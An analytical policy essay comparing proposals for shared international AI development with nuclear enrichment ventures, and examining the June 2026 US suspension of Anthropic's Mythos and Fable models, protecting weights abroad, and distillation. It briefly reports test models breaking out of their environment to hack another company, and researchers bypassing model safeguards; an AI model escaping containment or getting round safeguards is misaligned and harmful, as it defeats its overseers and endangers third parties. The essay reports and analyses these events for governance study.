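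Members could use the finished model in two ways. Under hosted access, their users would reach it on the central cluster. Alternatively, the partnership would send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and run it for local users. Belfield compares sending out the weights to shipping low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations. An international agency would monitor the recipients for copying and for retraining that gave the model dangerous abilities, as the IAEA monitors recipients of nuclear fuel for misuse.

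The comparison with low-enriched uranium (LEU) makes sending out model weights look safer than it is. Unlike reactor fuel, weights are not used up, and their holder can copy and alter them. A licensed data centre is more like a sealed centrifuge plant, whose operator can keep producing for years without being able to build a better machine. But weights are much easier to copy than a centrifuge, so the safety of this arrangement depends on how well the seal keeps the operator from extracting them.

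### What partners would receive

GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes sharing the resources used to build AI, such as chips, data and training methods, from sharing access to finished systems. Under Belfield's proposal, allies would help pay for the resources but would mostly receive access to finished systems.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that mid-sized economies build frontier models together, without relying on the United States or China. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the organisation that ran the first global satellite network. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that only one international body be allowed to develop advanced AI.

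The four things that a partner can get from a shared enrichment enterprise also serve to sort these designs:

| Design | Product | Ownership | A say in decisions | Technology | Nearer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Hosted access, or weights for licensed bodies | Joint investment in a cluster in the United States | Consultation | Limited | Eurodif |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Guaranteed use of joint models | Pooled money, chips and data | Shared among members | Shared, including trade secrets | Urenco |
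| Forethought, founding members | Use of the AI and a return on capital | Shared investment | Weighted votes, with American control | Full access | Urenco |
| Forethought, later members | Use of the AI | Undecided | Undecided | Limited | Eurodif |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | A share of the benefits | Joint support by member states | Joint oversight | Kept inside the body | Eurodif |

Belfield's partnership resembles Eurodif because one country would host the plant, guard the technology and make the decisions, while the others helped to pay. It offers partners less in one respect. Eurodif's members were entitled to a fixed share of the output, whereas Belfield leaves the allies' share to negotiation and expects the United States to benefit most. But unlike Belfield's allies, Italy and Iran had nothing that the host's plant needed to run.

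### A partnership of middle powers

The *Blueprint*, published by an Oxford research group in November 2025, begins by noting that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Abecassis and colleagues argue that other countries must either depend on American or Chinese models, or use less AI and fall behind. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion. They doubt that any one mid-sized economy could keep up with these costs but think a group could.

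Members would contribute chips, researchers, data and money, and do much of the work at a few central sites. They would share the inventions and trade secrets from the joint work, and each would keep its rights to what it had contributed. The Treaty of Almelo similarly separated the partners' earlier know-how from the results of joint research. Governments would supervise the project but let its managers act quickly, as they do at Urenco. These features make the plan more like Urenco. The plan does not specify whether members would license the models, use them on central machines or release them to everyone.

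The members would start from a weaker position than Urenco's founders, each of which had a working centrifuge before they began collaborating. None of the *Blueprint*'s prospective members can sustain frontier development alone. They would also rely on chips sold largely by American companies while competing with American AI developers, whereas Urenco did not have to buy its rotors from the United States.

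In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht considers middle powers "exceedingly unlikely" to build frontier AI because they lack the necessary combination of money, energy, chips, talent and revenue. Leicht advises them to negotiate good terms for importing it instead. *The Moonshot*, also by Leicht, adds that only a committed bloc could hope to withstand foreign pressure, which might extend to trade and security cooperation.

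Supporters cite Airbus, which Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) describes as a joint European answer to Boeing that became the world's largest aircraft maker. But Airbus had decades to catch up. Abecassis and colleagues give better examples in DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which built models close to the leading ones while spending less. Their results make a useful model slightly behind the frontier a realistic aim, though such a model would not end the dependence that the *Blueprint* warns about.

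### Access without a say

In *Access is Not Safety* (August 2026), Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, two researchers with ties to Uppsala University, argue that buying access leaves a country exposed even when the product is excellent. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model that could find flaws in critical software. Anthropic opened it to European organisations on 2 June, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. It lifted the order on 1 July.

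Europe lost access for less than three weeks, while Iran never received any uranium from Eurodif. Both happened because the government of the supplier's country could stop delivery and the customer had no vote. A reserve like a fuel bank would have been little help to Europe, because the older AI model it held might have missed flaws that the newest one could find.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also make an argument about safety. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. A customer has no influence over how a developer trains and tests such models, or how fast it moves. Members of a joint project would have that influence over their own models. The two researchers concede that this would not automatically make the project careful.

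The argument is stronger for reducing dependence than for improving safety. A European partnership could decide how to train its own models, but it would have no vote at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the incidents of that summer happened. To influence American companies, it would need something to bargain with, such as a competitive model or control over part of the chip supply.

Poorer countries have even less to bargain with. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controlling AI through chips could leave them with systems they "can use but cannot govern". It suggests pairing such controls with help for these countries to build computing capacity, possibly shared between several states.

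### Votes and technology at Intelsat

Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement between the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested in the satellites and paid to use them. In exchange, they received service, a return on their capital, free access to the technical data, and the right to own ground stations. France did not give its partners in Eurodif this kind of access to technical data.

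The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Important decisions also required 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them for good. An agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. The United States had accepted from the start that it would lose influence later in exchange for a quick agreement on good terms.

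Forethought argues that Intelsat would be a practical model for a joint project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. It does not claim that such a project is desirable. Because AGI would have greater military uses than Intelsat's satellites did, the project might share all its technology with a few founders and less with countries that joined later.

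Founders would be in a position closer to that of Urenco's partner states because they would get the technology itself, though without the equal votes of the Treaty of Almelo. Later members would be closer to Eurodif's partners. The difficulty is deciding which countries would be founders. Forethought suggests that trust would be easiest within the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Yet it also observes that AGI development depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, both outside the alliance. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the partners that the United States needs most, might therefore be offered the lesser terms, and they would have good reason to refuse.

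### One developer and a ban on the rest

MAGIC would develop advanced AI in a highly secure organisation while its member states enforced a moratorium on it everywhere else. Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, would remain legal. Hausenloy and colleagues would divide the benefits fairly among the members, while *Taking control* (2023) proposes spreading the benefits of safe systems worldwide and capping the computing power available to other developers. It also describes closed facilities, an isolated network and security clearances.

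MAGIC applies the Acheson-Lilienthal division between dangerous and safe work to software. It resembles Eurodif more than Urenco, since members would receive benefits while the technology stayed inside the consortium. It shares Urenco's rule against competing with the joint enterprise, but in a much stricter form. The Treaty of Almelo let Britain keep enriching uranium for its own weapons, whereas a worldwide ban on advanced AI would have to cover armed forces as well.

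*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a single global project as one possible condition for ending a halt to AI development. It warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any one member state, which gives governments a reason not to create it. The project's location would also matter, because the host state could seize it. Baruch counted on swift punishment to deter a seizure, but if a host seized the world's only advanced AI, the governments that had to punish it would have no comparable AI.

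### What the wider literature uses the analogy for

These designs belong to a larger body of research that Hatz, who also worked on the Oxford *Blueprint*, reviewed in 2025. Hatz searched Scopus, Web of Science, arXiv and the wider web for works in English, followed up their references, and kept 43 that drew on a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI. They fall into four problem areas:

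- The early governance of a transformative technology, where authors study the Manhattan Project and the failure of the Baruch Plan.
- International security and strategy, including deterrence between rival AI powers and limits on the spread of chips.
- International institutions and agreements, especially an "IAEA for AI" and ways to verify a treaty.
- Domestic safety regulation, with lessons from nuclear regulators, accident reporting and liability law.

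Hatz's central finding is that the analogy between AI and nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from approaches that failed, and discuss radical proposals more easily. Most of the works on an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits, and many authors reject copying any single institution. The Baruch Plan is a typical cautionary example. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept a scheme that preserves one country's lead.

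The review's favourable result is partly due to how Hatz selected works. Hatz left out those that discussed the analogy without making recommendations, so the review was bound to find works that used it. Hatz's defence of the analogy also gives less support to proposals for shared plants. People can learn from a failed treaty however different AI is, but Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and Belfield's comparison with LEU deliveries is close to a direct transfer. The nuclear precedents in the review are mostly wartime projects, treaties and inspectorates, not jointly owned enrichment companies.

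### Objections to the analogy

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work like an export cartel, which needs a material that nobody else can get. AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, competitors may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

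Natural uranium is easy to buy, but enriched uranium is scarce, mainly because few states can produce it. Governments therefore control machines and skills in the nuclear case, as they do with AI. Chip production is more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies.

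This answers the objection for training but not for finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy and distribute them without the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material. Even for training, the answer may weaken with time. Belfield concedes that the case for these institutions would weaken if developers learned to spread training across distant data centres. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are counting on that advance to let European countries pool their chips, though nobody has yet shown the newest methods working at the scale of the largest models.

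AI Frontiers also objects that AI becomes more valuable by degrees as it improves, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. This is a strong argument against treating the spread of AI like the spread of bombs, but its implications for sharing are mixed. A supplier can hand over last year's model and keep its lead, so it gives up less by sharing. But an old model may be useless against a rival's new one, whereas reactor fuel made to an old specification still runs the reactor it was made for. A guarantee of AI supply would therefore have to specify how far behind the frontier the partner's model could fall.

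Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Private ownership does not rule out a joint enterprise, since private utilities own part of Urenco and Intelsat hired companies to develop its satellites. But Urenco's founding governments largely controlled the centrifuge programmes they pooled. The American government does not own the leading AI models, and Belfield estimates that nationalising the companies would cost trillions of dollars. Private ownership is therefore a bigger obstacle to an arrangement like Urenco, in which partners exchange technology, than to one in which partners pay a company for its product.

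AI is also far more general than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring its enrichment, but no single measurement separates harmless uses of a general model from dangerous ones. This generality makes AI harder to police. It also makes it more damaging for a state to lose access, because so much of its economy may come to rely on AI.

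Finally, critics doubt that governments could build such institutions in time. Belfield expects the work to take years or decades, and the IAEA needed about thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement. Intelsat's members moved much faster, signing their interim agreement two years after the American law that started the project, because they kept the group small and put off the hardest questions. Urenco's founders brought their treaty into force within sixteen months, but merging their national industries took about two more decades.

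## Supplying AI to states that do not hold the model weights

Belfield's partnership would give allies either hosted access or the weights themselves. As an intermediate option, an owner can install a locked copy of its model in the customer's country, reserve computing time for the customer, or adapt the model to the customer's needs. The main difference for the customer is what it could still use if the owner stopped supplying it, while the owner also has to consider what the customer's government could seize.

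### Five ways to supply AI

| Form of supply | What the customer gets | What the owner can still do | What a seizure would yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from abroad | Answers | Cut the customer off, limit its use, block requests | Nothing, because the machines are abroad |
| Sealed data centre in the customer's country | Answers from machines on its own soil | Withhold the key or updates | Chips, and the weights if the seal fails |
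| Reserved computing time | Use of chips, but no model | Refuse the time, if it controls the chips | The chips, if they are in the country |
| Customised version | A model adapted to its needs | Withdraw it, or reject the customer's training data | Depends on where the model runs |
| Released weights | A copy to run and alter | Withhold later versions | Nothing new, because the customer already has a copy |

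Hosted access gives the owner detailed control. The American company Anthropic, for example, runs smaller AI systems called classifiers alongside its Fable 5 model to look for dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sends blocked requests to an older model and notifies the user. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, so a government that uses the model leaves a record of its questions with a foreign company.

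A sealed data centre can keep requests inside the country. Reserved computing time resembles a member's quota at the Angarsk centre, except that the customer must supply its own model.

A customised version is a model that the owner has trained further, perhaps on the customer's laws or language. It usually stays on the owner's machines, so a customer that loses access also loses the work it put into customisation. Customisation is also risky for the owner. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to weaken a closed model's safeguards with only ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20.

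### How encryption is meant to protect weights abroad

Anyone can encrypt weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. "Confidential computing" is meant to protect them at that point. In a sealed data centre it would work roughly like this:

1. The owner ships the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. The server sets up a protected area that the building's own administrators cannot read.
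3. The server sends the owner a statement of the hardware and software it is running, signed with a secret that the chipmaker built in. This step is called attestation.
4. If the statement is correct, the owner sends the key. The server decrypts the weights only inside the protected area, and the approved software sends out answers but never weights.

The owner can also use casings that erase the key when opened, and can make the key expire unless the owner renews it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and proposes chips that would limit how much computing anyone could do without attestation.

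The protection is much stronger against remote hackers and curious technicians than against a host government. In October 2025, academic researchers defeated it on up-to-date servers with Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. In some cases they extracted the secret that signs the attestation, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a sealed one. They showed that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attacks required physical access, and the manufacturers said their products were not designed to withstand such attacks. The government of a country with a sealed data centre could get physical access by sending in the police.

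AI companies also have trouble protecting weights in their own buildings. RAND, an American research institute, grades their security on five levels, and the highest is meant to stop the most capable states. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third level, which would "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, but its new standard was still not meant to stop the most capable states.

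### Seizing a data centre and seizing a centrifuge plant

A government that seized a sealed centrifuge plant would still have to copy the machines part by part to build more. If it seized a data centre and the seal on the model held, the owner would stop renewing the key, and the government would have chips it could use for other models but not the model itself. If the seal failed, the government would have the complete weights and could immediately run copies on any suitable chips, including those in other countries. A working seal therefore protects a model better than a casing protects a centrifuge, but a single failure exposes the weights permanently. On the 2025 evidence, an owner should install abroad only models whose theft it could tolerate.

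If the owner has to renew the key every week, a sealed data centre protects the customer against a cut-off little better than hosted access does. A key that lasted a year would give the customer time to find another supplier, but it would also give a hostile host a year of use and more time to attack the hardware.

### The interruption of June 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and offered it only to vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing. On 2 June, according to CPO Magazine, the company said it would offer an early version, Mythos Preview, to 150 more organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, across about 15 countries. A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners. It also released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

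On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and could not otherwise be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

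The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. On that evidence, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners.

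Access returned in stages, starting with American users. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

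Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey date the return of Europe's access to Mythos 5 to 1 July, but that date applies to Fable 5, not to ENISA's access to Mythos 5. The European Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The order caused only part of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic had also spent months negotiating terms. Accounts differ on whether ENISA had used any version of Mythos before the order. By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

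European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary by the law professor Christakis, finds no sign of a deliberate move against Europeans. Christakis is probably right, since the order followed a report about safeguards and Americans lost the models too. But such an order cuts off customers that depend on a model whatever the motive, and the government restored Americans' access to Mythos 5 first.

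### How Britain and the EU responded

The British prime minister's office spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The White House reportedly replied that there was "zero chance". Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee warned in July that Britain's access to AI could be "cut off at the whim of its partners".

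In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent review of the effects of such a loss, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026). The review covers the disadvantage to British firms of going without a new model for even a few weeks, and whether foreign users could exploit flaws in British systems before anyone in Britain had fixed them.

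The government had already announced a £1.1 billion plan for chips and computing capacity. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* points out that such capacity does not guarantee access to the best models. A group of companies including BAE Systems is also planning a British frontier model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI.

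The EU negotiated with both Anthropic and the White House, while French leaders called for faster support for Mistral (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). On 7 July the Commission published a plan for AI and cybersecurity that consisted mostly of recommendations and still relied on negotiated access to American models (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026). The Commission and ENISA are working on common terms for access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them, due by the end of 2026.

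The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic forum to settle such disputes before they lead to a cut-off. It notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, which should give them some influence in Washington. None is known to have used that influence in June. The European and British measures may reduce dependence over several years, but they give no one an enforceable right to an American model.

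### What a fuel bank for AI could hold

The uranium fuel banks hold a product that can be stored for years. An equivalent for AI could store a model, guarantee computing time or arrange a second supplier.

A stored model would be a copy of the weights in a neutral country, running on sealed servers for states that had lost their normal supply. It would soon be out of date, since Mythos 5 had a successor within about three months. It would still be a reasonable reserve for ordinary work such as translation, but not for cybersecurity. The owner would have to deposit every new version, and the owner's government could weaken the reserve by stopping the deposits.

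American export controls might also apply to an American model stored abroad. Washington would then have to agree in advance to the model's release, much as suppliers of uranium would have to give up their consent rights. An AI bank would be an obvious target for thieves and would need enough chips to serve its users. The IAEA's bank is sized for one country's reactor, but after an order like the one in June, many countries would need the AI bank on the same day.

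Guaranteed computing time would stay useful longer than a model, because chips become outdated more slowly. It would matter most to countries without chips of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count of only 30 countries where public cloud companies offered AI chips. But a state would also need a good model to run, as a reactor needs fuel. If the chips are abroad, the host country can also refuse access.

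A second supplier helps when the first is slow or sets unacceptable terms. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, while its talks with Anthropic took months, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But two American companies are not independent suppliers if Washington objects. On 26 June, with the order against Anthropic still in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. The Commerce Department cleared them for public release on 9 July. An independent second supplier would have to be outside the United States, which for now means a Chinese model or a less capable European one.

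Companies can also promise to resist a cut-off. According to RUSI, Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. Microsoft's promise resembles Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance, except that the British promise comes from the government that could stop the supply. Microsoft cannot bind the American government, and it might have to suspend the service while the case was heard. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied the same day.

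### Open weights as a reserve

*The Economist* argued in the summer of 2026 that no country can realistically build its own frontier model. It recommended building data centres and keeping "a credible ability to switch to open-weight models", according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*. Open-weight models are the most practical form of fuel bank for AI, because a state can download the weights before a crisis and nobody can take them back. The state would also need chips to run the model, which the data centres would provide.

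Several governments already build on open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Smaller models of this kind run on ordinary servers, so a country without AI chips can use them.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The German Marshall Fund reports that the leading Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A hospital or tax office could probably use one of these Chinese models, but a cybersecurity agency would notice that it was less capable. A developer could also stop releasing weights. Its customers could keep the last version, but it would fall behind newer models, as any stored model does.

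Open weights also come without enforceable conditions like those on uranium from the IAEA's bank. Anyone can download and retrain them. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Anthropic blocks some requests to Fable 5 and looks for misuse, but a developer cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model that others run themselves.

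*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, users will move to systems that nobody monitors. The June order lasted less than three weeks, which was too short to test this. But it gave foreign governments a good reason to keep a copy of an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models are currently Chinese.

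## Whether AI model outputs give away the capability

Hosted access keeps a model's weights from the user, but the outputs can still give away some of its capability. A user can obtain dangerous outputs directly, such as code that breaks into a network, or train a rival model on a large number of outputs. Reactor fuel carries only a version of the second risk, since it shortens the path to a weapon only for a state with centrifuges to enrich it further.

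### Answers that do the damage themselves

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyberattacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI carried out or coordinated most of them. A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. A criminal group stole login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These attackers did not have the model's weights and did not need to train their own model.

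A customer can also use a model's answers as engineering help in building its own next model, rather than to copy the model that produced them. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and study model architectures, and that the Chinese company SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

In June 2025, AI Frontiers questioned whether AI's answers would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, and pointed out that having more physics PhDs also makes a country better able to build them. That doubt is still reasonable for biological and chemical weapons, where most of the evidence comes from tests, but it is much harder to maintain for cyberattacks, because the 2026 cases were real attacks.

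Filters do prevent some of this. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards than the older ones. But Fable came out only in June, so attackers had less time to try it. Better evidence comes from the Chinese company Zhipu, which tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems. The filters spoiled so many of the answers that Zhipu gave up. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they thought the safeguards on both were weaker.

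The filter protected Fable, but Zhipu could use less guarded models instead, just as other models could write the exploit code that prompted the June order. A filter on one model therefore blocks access only to capabilities that less guarded models lack.

Some harmful requests also can't be told apart from legitimate ones by their content. An engineer repairing a flaw needs the same description of it as an attacker exploiting it, which is one reason to give the strongest models only to vetted organisations. Requests for help with training a rival model look like ordinary programming, so an owner that blocked them would turn away many honest customers.

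Narrow tools avoid most of these problems. A service that only translates documents cannot write an exploit, so its output, like reactor fuel, is useful for only one purpose. But such a service gives a state much less than a general model would, so the state may still want one.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The usual steps are:

1. The copier assembles questions that cover the skill it wants.
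2. It sends them to the original model and stores the answers, with any reasoning that the original shows.
3. It discards answers that are wrong or useless.
4. It trains its own model, called the student, to produce the stored answers to the same questions.
5. It tests the student on questions that were not in the collection.

In step 4, the training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

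Here x is a question, y is the stored answer, and p is the probability the student model assigns to that answer. The sum falls as the stored answers become more likely. Distillation differs from stealing the original model's weights, because the student ends up with its own weights that produce similar behaviour. A worked solution teaches the student more than a bare result, because the student can learn each step.

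AI companies routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones. The dispute is about doing this with a competitor's model without permission.

### How much a copy recovers

*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (August 2026) describes a case that favours the copier. The paper had five leading models score 10,000 documents to predict which parts readers would pay attention to, and combined their scores. Small models then trained on those scores alone, without any data from human readers. One with 8 billion parameters, or weights, kept 90% of the combined scores' advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best of the five original models. It costs a few hundredths of a cent per document to run. Another with 150 million parameters kept 63% of the advantage.

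This also shows that a narrow tool protects its owner's other capabilities, but not the one the owner is selling. Scores are about as narrow as an output can be, and they still gave away most of the capability that produced them.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on answers from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which show only summaries of their reasoning. The small model's score rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and from 1% to between 12% and 16% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Part of the GSM8K gain probably came from learning how to set out an answer, since even small models can usually do some arithmetic.

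Allouah and colleagues also used an open model with 7 billion parameters as the original, so that its full reasoning was available to the student. The student, which had 3 billion parameters, scored about 57% on GSM8K, compared with 87% for the original, and 15% on MATH, compared with 62%. Measured from the same starting scores, the student closed about 65% of the gap on the easy GSM8K problems and 23% on the hard MATH problems.

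Distilling a model can take far less computing than training one from scratch. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) puts the computing needed to distill a model with 8 billion parameters at about 622 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), against an estimated 1.2 million to train such a model from scratch, a factor of roughly 1,900. The comparison overstates the saving if the distilled model started from already trained weights, as such models usually do, and it leaves out what it took to build the model it was distilled from.

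Model outputs are getting cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a more than 280-fold drop over two years in the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The newest models cost much more to run, but someone willing to settle for copying last year's abilities can buy the outputs needed at a falling price.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. A letter to American lawmakers in June added Alibaba, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and the September report gave much larger numbers:

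| Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
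| Alibaba, September report | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. At least 122 million exchanges in the later count either took place after 5 June or were ones Anthropic had missed when it wrote the letter.

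The totals also mix different activities. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. Moonshot saved some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. In its own experiments, Anthropic achieved large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies gathered, so 151 million exchanges did not necessarily transfer six times as much ability as 23 million.

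More worryingly, those experiments showed that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the answers collected from the original model hardly mention those subjects. This is apparently because the student learns general reasoning that it can apply to them. It does not inherit the original's safeguards. If this is right, an owner cannot keep a dangerous skill out of a copy just by making the original refuse questions about it.

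In September, three American security agencies supported the accusations in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of the advisory's details look careless. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September of that year.

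### Replies and doubts

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The spokesperson defended the practice more than denied it, and did not address the fraudulent accounts.

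Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, and quoted Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's February complaint beside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

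The sharpest technical dispute is over whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Fable 5, as the American government says. Researchers replied that nobody had published evidence of this, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The dates slightly favour the sceptics. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been on public sale for less than four weeks in total when the dispute broke out in late July, so its answers could probably have shaped only the last stage of K3's training.

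SCSP, an American policy group that favours stronger protection, acknowledges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the companies' counts. It also says that a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that distillation was the cause. On the index it uses, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025.

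Large-scale distillation very likely took place. Anthropic could trace some accounts to named researchers, and the Chinese government mainly replied that everyone does it. There is much weaker evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. The gap between US and Chinese models grew during 2025, when several of the distillation campaigns were already under way, though it might have grown more without them.

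### Defences and what they cost

Owners can restrict who uses their models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, bans accounts that it links to copying, and makes some users prove their identity. When it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another group. Uren expects this to continue, because resellers earn money from ordinary Chinese customers, such as students and programmers, and can also sell records of the conversations. He writes that the American order of June would probably have stopped distillation of Fable, but only by stopping everyone from using the model.

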